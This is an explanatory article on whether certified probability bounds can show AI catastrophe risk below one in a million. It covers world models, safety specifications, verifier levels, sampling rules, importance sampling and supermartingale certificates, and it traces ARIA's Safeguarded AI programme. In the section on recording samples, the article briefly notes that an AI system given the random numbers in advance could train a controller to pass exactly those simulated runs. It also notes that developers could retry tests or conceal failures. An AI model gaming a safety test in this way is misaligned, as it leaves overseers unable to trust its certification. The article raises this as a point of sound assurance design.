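# Can certified probability bounds show that the risk of catastrophe is below one in a million?

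## What would it mean to certify that a catastrophe is this unlikely?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a calculated limit on the harm they can do. An engineer describes the system's surroundings mathematically, defines harm in the same mathematical language, and then looks for a proof that the probability of harm is no higher than some number. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. It argued that safety-critical AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

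Developers mostly judge an AI system by asking it questions and counting the bad answers, or by having skilled people try to make it misbehave. These tests can show that a system has faults, but when they find none, developers still don't know how many remain. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues would rather follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges of the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

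How low a probability limit must be to be useful depends on how bad the failure would be. One in a hundred may be low enough for a minor fault, but for a catastrophe people want something like one in a million or less. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can prove limits that low when the model has many variables, contains neural networks or runs for a long time.

### World model, safety specification, verifier

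*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a controller for a national power grid as one application for a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The controller could be a neural network that reads the state of the grid every few seconds, then sets how much each power station generates and which batteries charge.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the grid responds to those decisions. It has variables for the load on each line, the charge in each battery and the frequency of the current. It includes physical effects, such as the drop in frequency when demand exceeds supply, and assigns probabilities to chance events, such as clouds passing over solar farms and transformers failing. It can leave out a great deal, but Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover every future effect of the system that bears on the harm in question,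 and to err on the pessimistic side where feasible.

The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes count as harm and how probable they may be. For the grid, it might require that the probability of more than a million homes losing power at any time in the next year stay below one in a million. The year is the *horizon*, the period the guarantee covers. This specification limits what may happen to the homes and places no direct condition on the controller's outputs. An instruction to run a certain power station at 400 megawatts therefore can't be judged safe or unsafe without a world model to predict its consequences.

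Writing a good specification is harder than the example suggests. Dalrymple offered a sample formula that requires the probability of the AI harming a person to be below one in ten thousand. It counts a person as harmed by the AI only if they would have escaped harm had the AI done nothing. If the formula were applied literally to a grid, a terrible controller would satisfy it, because a grid that nobody controls soon collapses and nearly every blackout would have happened anyway. The formula must instead compare the AI with the control system already in place.

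The *verifier* checks whether the controller meets the specification within the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues formally define the controller as a policy π, which turns past observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. The specification is a function ψ that assigns each pair of policy π and world model m a value between 0 and 1, here the probability of the big blackout. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range, here below 0.000001. This calculation is done entirely within m, so whether its result holds for the real grid also depends on whether the grid behaves like m.

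### Bounds and how far off they can be

A *sound upper bound* on p, the true probability of harm in the world model, is a number U together with a proof that p is at most U. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since 1 is a sound upper bound on any probability. Getting U close to p takes effort.

There are several ways to measure how close an upper bound U is to the true probability p. The *additive error* is U − p, and the *relative error* is (U − p)/p. *Tightness* is the ratio U/p, so a perfect bound has a tightness of 1 and a bound ten times the true probability has a tightness of 10.

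For everyday probabilities the choice of measure hardly matters. Take a verifier whose bounds may overshoot by as much as 0.01. Asked for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, it returns at worst 0.51, which is good enough for almost any purpose. The same verifier, applied to rarer events, does this when it overshoots by the full amount:

| True probability p | Bound U | Tightness U/p | Relative error |
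|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 11 | 1,000% |
| 0.000001 | 0.010001 | 10,001 | 1,000,000% |

The additive error is the same in every row. A grid controller that causes a catastrophic blackout once in a million years gets a bound of about 1.0%, and one that causes a blackout once in a thousand years gets about 1.1%. Neither bound would persuade a regulator that the controller is safe. Even a controller that never fails could get a bound of 1% from this verifier, and improving the controller can't fix this because the error comes from the verifier.

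A constant *relative* error is much easier to work with. If a verifier's bounds are always a hundred times too high, a controller with a true probability of one in a hundred million still passes a one-in-a-million test. The operator can compensate for the loose bounds by making the system safer, say by keeping more power stations in reserve, although this gets expensive and is probably hopeless if the bounds are a million times too high.

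In the easiest case, the verifier can show that harm is impossible in the model, so p and U are both exactly zero. Proofs about software often do this, for example by showing that no input makes the program write outside its own memory. This is impossible for the grid if every line has some independent chance of failing, because then there is some chance that they all fail at once.

A proof of any of this may be enormous, and an AI system may well find it, so the proposals rely on *certificates*. A certificate is an object that lets a simple checker confirm a bound without repeating the search that produced the certificate. Similarly, finding the factors of a very large number can take a computer years, but multiplying them together to check the answer takes an instant. For the grid, the certificate might be a function that scores every state by how dangerous it is, and the checker would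 confirm that the scores satisfy a few inequalities. Dalrymple wanted certificates because they let powerful, opaque AI systems do the searching while people need to trust only the checker.

A checker confirms only that a bound is valid, and a valid bound can be arbitrarily loose. For example, an AI system could return a valid certificate that the risk of a blackout is at most 30% even if the true risk is far lower.

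### Proved bounds and estimates that converge

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Level 0 provides no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly clever kinds of testing, and level 5 uses a system's internal states to search for inputs that make it fail. The upper levels are as follows.

- **Level 6** is probabilistic inference that converges in the limit. If the procedure ran forever, it would eventually cover every possible input.
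- **Level 7** adds a directed search, so that the procedure starts with the regions where trouble seems likeliest. Full coverage still comes only in the limit.
- **Level 8** adds a formula for how much of the state space the procedure has covered after a finite run, and so how much remains.
- **Level 9** is a sound bound: the true probability of failure is at most the number that the verifier returns. A proof that the probability is zero belongs here too.
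- **Level 10** is a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check themselves.

The difference between levels 7 and 8 matters most for rare events. Suppose the big blackout happens only if four particular lines fail on the same winter evening. A level 6 verifier that has not yet come across this combination puts the probability at zero. Given enough time the estimate will rise to the correct value, but nobody watching the screen can tell whether that will take an hour or a century. Level 7 improves the odds of finding the four lines early and still provides no figure for the remaining error. At level 8 there is such a figure, and the operator can add it to the estimate to get an upper limit. (If the procedure relies on random samples, the limit may carry a small probability of being wrong because the sample was unlucky.)

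Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. They do not insist on level 10 for formal proofs, because a program of a few hundred lines can check them. Their definition of a guaranteed safe system is looser. It accepts a proof certificate, a probabilistic bound or an "asymptotic guarantee", which holds only in the limit. So a system can count as "guaranteed safe" even if nobody has proved a numerical bound for it.

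The scale also ranks guarantees by kind and ignores the size of the probabilities involved. A level 9 verifier that returns 0.3 for the grid ranks above a level 8 verifier that returns two in a million with an error of at most one in a million, though most operators would much prefer the second result.

### Choices without probabilities

The grid model so far assigns a probability to everything uncertain. But nobody knows some of these probabilities, such as the chance that a human operator overrides the controller on a given night or that a saboteur attacks a substation. Made-up figures for them would directly affect the bound.

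The alternative is *nondeterminism*, where the model lists what might happen without giving probabilities, and the bound has to hold for the worst case on the list. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, as opposed to Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to handle both, so in their formal definition the model returns a *set* of probability distributions for each state and action, where an ordinary probabilistic model would return a single distribution.

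Their main reason is that many world models will have to include human behaviour. They doubt that anyone could build a model of it that is both accurate and understandable, since such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. With nondeterminism, the modeller doesn't have to predict what each person will do. The model specifies a class of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to establish safety for every behaviour in that class.

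Uncertainty about a model's input probabilities raises the bound. Suppose a blackout requires two lines to fail independently on the same day, and engineers know only that each line's daily failure probability lies between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. The joint probability then lies between one in ten billion and one in a million. A sound upper bound must be at least one in a million, even if the lines are in fact very reliable. The calculation is exact, so the ten-thousandfold gap comes entirely from what the engineers do not know. For a model of this sort, the "true probability" used to measure the bound's tightness is the worst-case probability.

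The list of possible operator behaviours can also be too broad. If it includes switching off every line at once, the worst-case probability of a blackout is 1, and no verifier can certify a lower figure. Somebody has to decide which behaviours to rule out, and each exclusion is an assumption that could be false.

### What ARIA asked for, and what it funds now

ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme set out to show that this could work in practice. In its first thesis, from early 2024, Dalrymple, then the programme's director, described a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check another AI system against a world model before anyone deployed it. The gatekeeper would need a certificate that, for every plausible starting condition, the probability of events taking an unsafe course is at most p%. Dalrymple did not specify a value for p. One part of the programme was to train a controller for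 a complex system in simulation. The controller was to have proven probabilistic bounds and outperform uncertified rivals. Dalrymple acknowledged that most people thought the standard impossible or impracticable.

By August 2024, Dalrymple had revised his thesis to extend the machine-learning work "beyond sound bounds" to estimates that are correct only in the limit, provided that they included an adversarial search for failures. These are levels 7 to 9 on the scale above. He also called it uncertain whether AI systems could find the proofs he wanted. As a parallel route, he proposed accepting the recorded trace of a randomised calculation as a kind of certificate, with the random numbers drawn from a public source to show that nobody had picked them. Checking such a trace confirms that the calculation was run as specified. The accuracy of the answer depends on the algorithm, and one that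 converges only in the limit may have no error bound for a finite run.

In November 2025 ARIA stopped the selection for the £18m machine-learning award. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that he now expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive "by default", without a dedicated team. ARIA later dropped the planned second round of physical applications, such as grids and supply chains, and moved that effort to cybersecurity. The programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, also attributes this change to the pace of progress, which had ended the hope that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

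Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote the new thesis of May 2026. Her *Safeguarded AI* gives two reasons for the change: AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The £18m went to tools that AI agents can use to write and check formal proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application. ARIA's call for proposals that month, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), sought machine-checked proofs about security-critical software. Many properties of such software either hold or don't, so a proof can show that a breach is impossible in the model without having to bound a small probability.

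ARIA did not cite the feasibility of tight bounds as a reason for any of these steps. Ammann came closest when she said that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", but she then recommended certificates that are themselves neural networks, which an AI system can train and a small checker can confirm. The change of course is therefore weak evidence that tight bounds are unachievable. But it removed the certified controller and the second round of physical applications, the two parts of the programme where researchers would have tried hardest to produce such bounds.

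Ammann still wants the tools to express specifications such as an upper bound on the probability of harm, and still lists energy grids among the later targets. Work on some of the underlying theory also continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists as active a project on supermartingale certificates, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham. These certificates are functions whose starting value bounds the probability of harm.

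## How small are the thresholds, and can sampling reach them?

Regulators in other industries set numerical limits on the risk of catastrophe decades ago, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several of them. In US aviation, a failure that would keep an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator has two limits for the risk that a plant kills a member of the public. Above one in 10,000 per year the risk is unacceptable, and below one in a million per year it is "broadly acceptable". Between these limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

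There is no agreed limit on acceptable risk from advanced AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists how much risk to accept as an unsolved question. Koessler and colleagues advised companies to set risk limits but to base decisions mainly on a model's capabilities, because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to use directly. Tight, sound bounds would weaken that objection, at least for systems that somebody can model.

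Stuart Russell has proposed limits on the risk of the worst case, human extinction. In pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the risk people would accept as reasonable "would be closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He wanted the risk to be no worse than the background risk from asteroids. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he based the limit on nuclear power. If people tolerate a yearly meltdown risk of one in ten million, he said, the limit for extinction would have to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

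The New World's *Germansplaining* reports that Russell started from a meltdown risk of one in a million and still arrived at one in 100 million for extinction. This may be a reporting error, but the figure is in any case a judgement about orders of magnitude. Russell's earlier proposal did not include a number. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told the US Senate that developers should have to demonstrate safety before release, and suggested starting with proofs that a system will never do certain things, such as copy itself or break into other computers.

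### Per year, per hour, per action

These limits come in different units. A year has about 8,766 hours, so one in a million per year is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, nearly nine times stricter than the aviation limit. If an AI system takes a billion actions a year, the same yearly limit allows an average risk of 10⁻¹⁵ per action.

| Limit | Per year | Per hour | Per action, at a billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
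| UK nuclear, unacceptable above | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹³ |
| US aviation, for an aircraft always in flight | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 8.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| UK nuclear, broadly acceptable below | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Russell, extinction | 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁷ |

The last column is a risk budget. If the probabilities of harm for all the actions in a year add up to less than one in a million, the yearly risk is also below one in a million, whether or not the actions are independent. The budget can be divided unevenly, so a grid controller could use half of it on one dangerous manoeuvre each winter and still meet the yearly limit.

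The number of running copies of a system also matters. If a million copies each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is one a year. Russell's limit is for humanity as a whole, so the combined risk from all AI systems would have to stay below it.

### What a clean record proves

The simplest way to bound a small probability is to run the system many times and count the failures. Say an engineer makes N independent runs under identical conditions and sees no catastrophe. If each run has a probability p of ending in one, the probability of N clean runs is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). Setting this equal to the confidence parameter δ and solving for p gives the zero-failure rule:

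p ≤ ln(1/δ) / N

A system with p above the bound would have had less than a δ chance of passing the test. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the bound is 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. A bound of one in a million therefore requires 3 million clean runs. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises that number only to about 14 million, because the number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. For any δ, lowering the bound by a factor of ten requires ten times as many runs.

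The 3-million-run test allows no failures, so a system can fail it even when its true risk is below one in a million. A system with a true risk of exactly one in a million would fail the test 95% of the time, one ten times safer about 26% of the time, and one a hundred times safer about 3% of the time. An engineer can allow for some bad luck by planning a longer test that tolerates one failure, which needs about 4.7 million runs at 95% confidence.

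The bound depends on N, not on how safe the system is, so a controller that never fails gets the same 3/N as one that fails once in a billion runs. Sampling therefore has the additive error described earlier, and only more samples can shrink it.

### Testing in the world

Under the rule, testing a power grid controller to one in a million per year through real operation would take 3 million years without a big blackout. Testing to the aviation limit would take 3 billion flight hours, or about 340 years for a fleet of a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Any change to the software restarts the count, because the earlier record applies only to the old program. The worst catastrophes can't be tested this way at all, because a failed run would be the catastrophe.

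In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that no statistical method could establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Direct testing takes far too long. They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how the time between failures lengthens as programmers fix faults, but found that these also require too much testing.

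Engineers also proposed having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote on the output. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs, and their failures are independent, both fail on the same run only once in ten billion runs. Butler and Finelli did not accept that the failures would be independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, and showing by experiment that joint failures are as rare as one in ten billion would take as many runs as testing any other system to that level.

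In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini considered a wider range of evidence, including models of a system's structure and informal arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these sources supported somewhat stronger claims, but not strong enough ones. Littlewood's later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the levels of reliability that could be justified scientifically "relatively modest". Aviation authorities still approve critical software for airliners based on how its developers specified, reviewed and tested it, without requiring a measured failure rate.

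Bayesian statistics can take some of that other evidence into account, and a conservative version does so while assuming as little as possible. Suppose that engineers are 90% sure, before any testing, that a controller has no dangerous fault at all. They don't know what its risk would be if it had one, so they put the remaining 10% where it does the most damage to their case, just above the one-in-a-million limit. A much worse controller would soon give itself away in testing, and one just above the limit is the hardest to catch. After N clean runs, their remaining doubt is

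0.1 × e^(−N/1,000,000) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−N/1,000,000))

The doubt falls to 5% after about 750,000 runs, a quarter of what the zero-failure rule requires. That saving is useful for a simulation, but for a power grid, 750,000 runs would take 750,000 years. Engineers who can test for only a few years must already be almost 95% sure, and if they start at 95% they need no tests. The prior belief also helps less as the standard of confidence rises. With the same prior belief as in the 750,000-run case, reducing the doubt to one in a million would take 11.6 million clean runs, compared with 13.8 million under the zero-failure rule.

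All these calculations treat the runs as independent, but runs in real operation seldom are. A hundred mild winters provide little evidence about a severe one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argued that a Bayesian assessment doesn't need this assumption. Dropping it can't shorten the required testing, though, because a bound that allows for more possibilities is never lower.

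AI evaluations also differ from the conditions of use. Dalrymple pointed out that users will prompt the model in ways the evaluator didn't test, and will build it into larger programs that call it repeatedly. The zero-failure rule bounds the risk only for questions drawn the way the evaluator drew them, so even a billion test answers without a failure don't bound the risk in use if people are searching for questions that cause harm.

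### Testing in a world model

A simulated year may take an hour to run, and a simulated blackout hurts nobody. If the world model is a program that assigns a probability to everything uncertain, each run is a draw from exactly the distribution that the safety specification is about. The zero-failure rule then gives a genuine bound on the probability of harm in the model, apart from the δ chance of an unlucky sample. (It says nothing about whether the model is right.)

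The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the model, because the formula uses only whether each simulated year ends with a blackout. The simulation can have ten variables or ten million, and the controller can be a few lines of code or a neural network with a trillion parameters. Nobody has to look inside the network. A larger model takes longer to run, but 14 million runs are still enough for a bound of one in a million with δ at one in a million.

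For many systems this is feasible. A simulation that takes one second per run needs about 160 days on a single processor core, or four hours on a thousand. Simulating the grid controller takes much more computation. If it makes a decision every four seconds, a simulated year contains nearly 8 million decisions. At a thousandth of a second each, one year takes 2.2 hours, and 14 million years take about 30 million core-hours. That is about two weeks on 100,000 cores, which is expensive but costs far less than a national blackout.

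Sampling is therefore a rival to proof. On the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, it is at level 8, one level below a sound bound. A proof technique that gives a limit of 30% for a complicated neural controller isn't much use if two weeks of simulation give a limit of one in a million.

If the controller were a large AI model that took one second per decision, the same test would need 30 billion core-hours. Russell's limit of one in 100 million would multiply either figure by a hundred. Simulating single actions instead of whole years doesn't reduce the total. Three million years at a billion actions a year comes to 3 × 10¹⁵ actions, and the zero-failure rule gives the same number for a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per action.

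### Choices and second attempts

Nondeterminism is a more basic obstacle to sampling than computing time. The simulator can't draw a human operator's decision at random if the model gives no probabilities for it, and the bound has to hold for the worst decision. If the operator chooses between two settings each day, there are 2³⁶⁵ possible schedules for a year, more than 10¹⁰⁹, and each has its own probability of a blackout. Sampling can bound that probability for any one schedule, but there are far too many to test. An optimiser can search for the most dangerous schedule, but if it finds no dangerous ones, it may have missed one. The modeller can make sampling possible again by assigning probabilities to the operator's choices, but the bound then depends on made-up figures.

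Then there is δ. A limit of one in a million with 95% confidence looks odd, since a 5% chance of having approved a dangerous controller seems to swamp the one in a million. The danger is smaller than it looks. Assume that the model is accurate and that the operator deploys the controller only if it gets through N simulated years without a blackout. The probability that it passes and then causes a blackout in its first real year is

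p × (1 − p)^N

The chance that a controller passes N test runs and then fails in its first year is p(1 − p)^N, where p is its chance of failure in each run and in that year. This product is small for a safe controller because p is small, and small for a dangerous one because it will almost certainly fail the test. Its maximum, at p = 1/(N + 1), is about 0.37/N. With 370,000 clean runs, the chance of passing and then failing in the first year is therefore at most one in a million for any p, and the bound does not involve δ.

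But this covers only a single attempt. AI developers train many versions, and if they submit one after another until one passes, the chances of one passing by luck add up. With a thousand versions, the limit of 0.37/N becomes 370/N. The zero-failure rule has the same problem. At δ = 0.05, on average one of every 20 controllers just over the limit will pass. Developers can correct for this by dividing δ by the number of attempts and using fresh random numbers each time. Allowing for a thousand attempts with a total δ of one in a million only raises the number of runs needed per attempt from 14 million to about 21 million. Someone has to count the attempts honestly, including those that a training program made on its own.

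### Making rare failures common

Plain simulation spends nearly all its time on uneventful years. In importance sampling, the engineer changes the probabilities in the simulator so that failures happen often, then weights each failure to correct for the change.

If a blackout happens only when four particular lines fail on the same evening, and each line fails independently with probability 0.01, then it happens on average once in 100 million evenings. Plain simulation would need a huge number of runs to measure a probability that small. An engineer can instead raise each line's failure probability to 0.5 in the simulation, so that all four fail in one run out of 16 on average. Each of these runs gets a weight of (0.01/0.5)⁴, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is the probability of all four failing under the original settings divided by the probability under the raised ones. One sixteenth of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷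 is 10⁻⁸, the correct answer, and 1,600 runs are enough to estimate it to within about 10%.

This works because the engineer knew which four lines mattered. Suppose the controller also has a software fault that blacks out the grid if a certain sensor breaks while all four lines are working. The sensor breaks on one evening in 100,000, so this fault is almost a thousand times more likely to cause a blackout than the four lines are. In the altered simulator, all four lines are working in only one run out of 16, so the fault appears about once in 1.6 million runs and will almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,600. The engineer gets an estimate of one in 100 million with an error of only 10%, when the true figure is about one in 100,000. In three million runs of the unaltered simulator, the fault would have appeared about 29 times.

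The estimate is unbiased. If the engineer repeated the exercise enough times, a few repetitions would include the sensor fault with a very large weight and bring the average up to the right value. But the engineer does it only once, and the error calculated from a sample can't reflect a kind of failure the sample doesn't contain.

Splitting reaches rare events in stages, without altering any probabilities. The engineer defines a series of warning levels, such as one line down, then two, then three. Whenever a run reaches the next level, the program makes several copies of it and continues each with different random numbers. The estimate is the product of the fractions of runs that get from each level to the next. If there are six stages and a tenth of the runs get through each, the result is one in a million, and a thousand runs per stage will estimate it to within roughly 25%. Splitting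 has a similar weakness, because the extra copies go to runs that look increasingly dangerous by the chosen measure, and not to a run that looks safe until it suddenly fails. Neural networks can fail in this way, on an input that looks ordinary.

An engineer can guard against unforeseen failures by running half the simulations with the original probabilities. Any kind of failure then turns up at least half as often as in plain simulation, so the zero-failure rule still bounds the probability of unforeseen failures, at 2 ln(1/δ)/N. Showing that this probability is below one in a million at 95% confidence takes 6 million runs, twice as many as plain simulation needs. Importance sampling makes it faster to measure known failure modes, but it can't by itself make it faster to show that there are no others.

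To do better, the engineer has to know something about where the failures can be. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed a version of importance sampling that can certify its result under such assumptions. They first run the simulator and train a neural network to draw a boundary around all the failures found. Then they use an optimisation program to find the most likely points within that boundary, and concentrate the sampling around them. The program can search the network exhaustively, so it doesn't overlook any part of the enclosed region. The method estimates the probability of the whole region, which is an upper bound on the probability of failure if the region contains every failure.

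That last requirement is the hardest to meet. It holds if the failures have a suitable shape, for example if harsher conditions never turn a failure into a success. Arief and colleagues tried the method on a driving algorithm, where assumptions of this kind are at least plausible. If a large neural network has an isolated fault somewhere in its input space, the first round of simulation can miss it, and the boundary will then leave it out.

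### Recording the sample

Someone who receives a sampling result also has to trust that the simulations were run. Dalrymple's recorded traces could show that they were. Plain simulation with the zero-failure rule has a stated error and δ after a finite number of runs, so its trace establishes a numerical bound.

The public source of random numbers would be a beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at fixed times. Without it, a developer could repeat the test until the numbers were favourable. A controller with twice the permitted risk has a 0.25% chance of getting through 3 million runs without a catastrophe, so it would pass after about 400 tries on average. The developer must also hand over the controller and the world model before the beacon publishes, because an AI system given the numbers in advance could train a controller to behave well in exactly those 3 million simulated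 years.

Checking a trace is simple but slow, because the checker has to repeat every run. Spot checks are too likely to miss concealed failures. If a developer concealed 30 blackouts among 3 million runs, the true risk would be about one in 100,000. A checker that repeated 10,000 randomly chosen runs would have only a 10% chance of finding any of the concealed blackouts.

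## How is a sound upper bound computed, and what makes it loose?

Sampling needs ten times as many runs to prove a bound ten times lower, and it can't handle choices that have no probabilities. A verifier can avoid both problems by calculating directly with the probabilities in the world model instead of sampling from them. The resulting bound has no δ because it doesn't depend on a random sample. Some methods add up the probabilities of the possible courses of events, while others search for a supermartingale certificate.

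### Adding up the cases

Suppose a power line breaks down, and in each hour the repair crew has one chance in ten of fixing it. The verifier follows events hour by hour. The line is back after one hour with probability 0.1, after two hours with probability 0.09, and so on. In some of these cases the delay causes a blackout, and the verifier adds up their probabilities. It has to stop somewhere, and when it does, there is still some chance that the line is out. The verifier doesn't know how those unfinished cases end, so it counts them all as blackouts:

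U = probability of the cases that end in harm + probability of the unresolved cases

In *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024) call the second term the residual mass. They prove that such bounds are sound, and that they converge to the true probability if the program is certain to finish eventually.

Programmers call each further pass through a loop an unrolling. After n unrollings, the chance that the line is still out is 0.9^n. The verifier can certify a limit of one in a million only once this chance falls below it, which takes 132 unrollings. If the crew were much slower and the line stayed out each hour with probability 0.999, it would take about 13,800. For the faster crew, a limit ten times lower needs only about 22 more unrollings.

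Unresolved probability mass adds directly to the upper bound, so the relative error is largest when the true probability is small. After 44 hours, the verifier still has about 1% of the mass unresolved, so it can't certify any limit below about 1%.

Upper bounds on conditional probabilities are looser because the verifier has to add the unresolved cases to the top of the fraction and leave them out of the bottom. Zaiser and colleagues use a puzzle in which someone throws a die until it shows a six, and every throw happens to be even. Given that, the probability that the first throw was a six is 2/3. A verifier that follows only two throws leaves 1/9 of the probability unresolved and gives an upper bound of 5/4, which is worse than the trivial bound of 1. A grid operator who asks for the risk of a blackout given tonight's sensor readings has the same problem, and it gets worse if the readings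 are unusual.

The number of cases can also become unmanageable. If each unrolling can go two ways, 132 unrollings produce 2¹³² histories, or about 5 × 10³⁹. The verifier can merge histories that reach the same state, since only the state affects what happens next. This works well if there are few states.

Quantities such as temperature and wind speed can take infinitely many values, so the verifier splits their range into intervals and analyzes each interval as a whole. With several quantities, the intervals combine into boxes. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) computes an upper bound by counting in full every box that might contain the event, even if the event takes up only a corner of it.

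Say the wind is a random number between 0 and 1, and the grid fails if it exceeds 0.9999995. The true probability of failure is one in two million. If the verifier uses a thousand equal intervals, it has to count the whole last interval, so its bound is one in a thousand. If it instead keeps halving the interval that contains the cut-off, the bound falls just below one in a million after 20 halvings. With many quantities, though, the edge of the harmful region passes through a huge number of boxes. Beutner and colleagues say that their tool generally struggles with such models.

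A loose bound can still catch mistakes. Beutner and colleagues ran two standard sampling methods on a problem about a lost pedestrian and got conflicting results. Both methods are supposed to converge on the right answer eventually, so they could not tell from the results alone which to believe. The guaranteed bounds were tight enough to rule one of them out.

### The gambler's fortune

A gambler starts with one dollar, plays only games that are fair or worse, and can't borrow. The chance of ever holding a million dollars is then at most one in a million. If it were any higher, the gambler could come out ahead on average by stopping at a million, which is impossible in such games.

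A supermartingale certificate applies this argument to safety by giving each state of the system a score, which plays the role of the fortune. The score V has to meet three conditions:

- V is never negative in any state the system can reach.
- V is at least 1 in every harmful state.
- From any other state in which the run continues, the average value of V after the next step is no higher than its value now.

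The bound follows in a few lines. Let the system run until harm occurs or until n steps have passed, whichever comes first. V does not rise on average at any step, so its average value at the end is at most its value at the start. In the runs that end in harm V is at least 1, and in all others it is at least 0. The average is therefore at least as large as the fraction of runs that end in harm:

probability of harm within n steps ≤ average final value of V ≤ V(start)

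This holds for every n, so the probability of *ever* reaching harm is also at most V(start). Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939 that if a non-negative quantity starts at V(start) and doesn't rise on average, its probability of ever reaching a is at most V(start)/a. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) explains that this is stronger than Markov's more familiar inequality, which covers only a single point in time.

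The ban on borrowing matters because a score that could go far below zero in a few runs could reach 1 in nearly all the others without rising on average. Similarly, a gambler with unlimited credit can double the stake after every loss and be almost sure of eventually winning a dollar, with a small chance of an enormous debt.

The checker checks only one step ahead from each state, so it doesn't have to follow whole runs, and the bound holds for runs of any length. The bound also covers choices that have no probabilities, because the third condition must hold for every available choice in every state. The checker therefore doesn't need to list an operator's 2³⁶⁵ possible schedules. Takisaka, Oyabu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Ranking and Repulsing Supermartingales for Reachability in Probabilistic Programs* that the bound stays sound for programs with such choices.

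### A walk with a known answer

A simple random walk shows how much the bound depends on the choice of V. The walk starts at 0 and at each step moves up by 1 with probability 0.3 or down by 1 with probability 0.7. It stops safely at −50, and reaching +17 counts as harm.

A classical formula for gamblers gives the exact probability of harm:

((7/3)⁵⁰ − 1) / ((7/3)⁶⁷ − 1)

This is almost exactly (3/7)¹⁷, or 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, so the walk meets a one-in-a-million limit with some room to spare.

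For a certificate, take V(x) = (7/3)^(x − 17), where x is the current position. It is always positive, and at +17 it equals 1. A step up multiplies it by 7/3 and a step down multiplies it by 3/7, so on average the next step multiplies it by

0.3 × 7/3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1

All three conditions hold. The starting value V(0) is (3/7)¹⁷, which exceeds the true probability by less than one part in 10¹⁸.

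The straight line V(x) = (x + 50)/67 is 0 at −50 and 1 at +17. It falls by an average of 0.4/67 at each step, which comfortably meets the third condition. Its starting value is 50/67, so it proves that the probability of harm is at most 0.75.

That bound is 1.3 million times too high, and no other straight line does better. The line must be at least 0 at −50 and at least 1 at +17, so its value at the start is at least about three quarters. Moving the safe stop down to −500 barely changes the true risk but raises the linear bound to 0.97. Without any safe stop, every sloping line would go below zero somewhere and violate the first condition. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) notes that linear certificates in general require first establishing limits on where the system can go. A neural network whose output is never negative meets the first condition without these limits.

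The linear certificate is also the one an engineer might try first. It is 1 minus the ratio of the distance from harm to the largest distance that can occur. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) points out that Ville's inequality requires any safety measure used in this way to have a maximum.

A curve helps, but the best quadratic certificate for this walk still only gives an upper bound of 0.56. The true probability falls by a factor of 7/3 with each position further from harm, and a quadratic can't match that decline over 17 positions.

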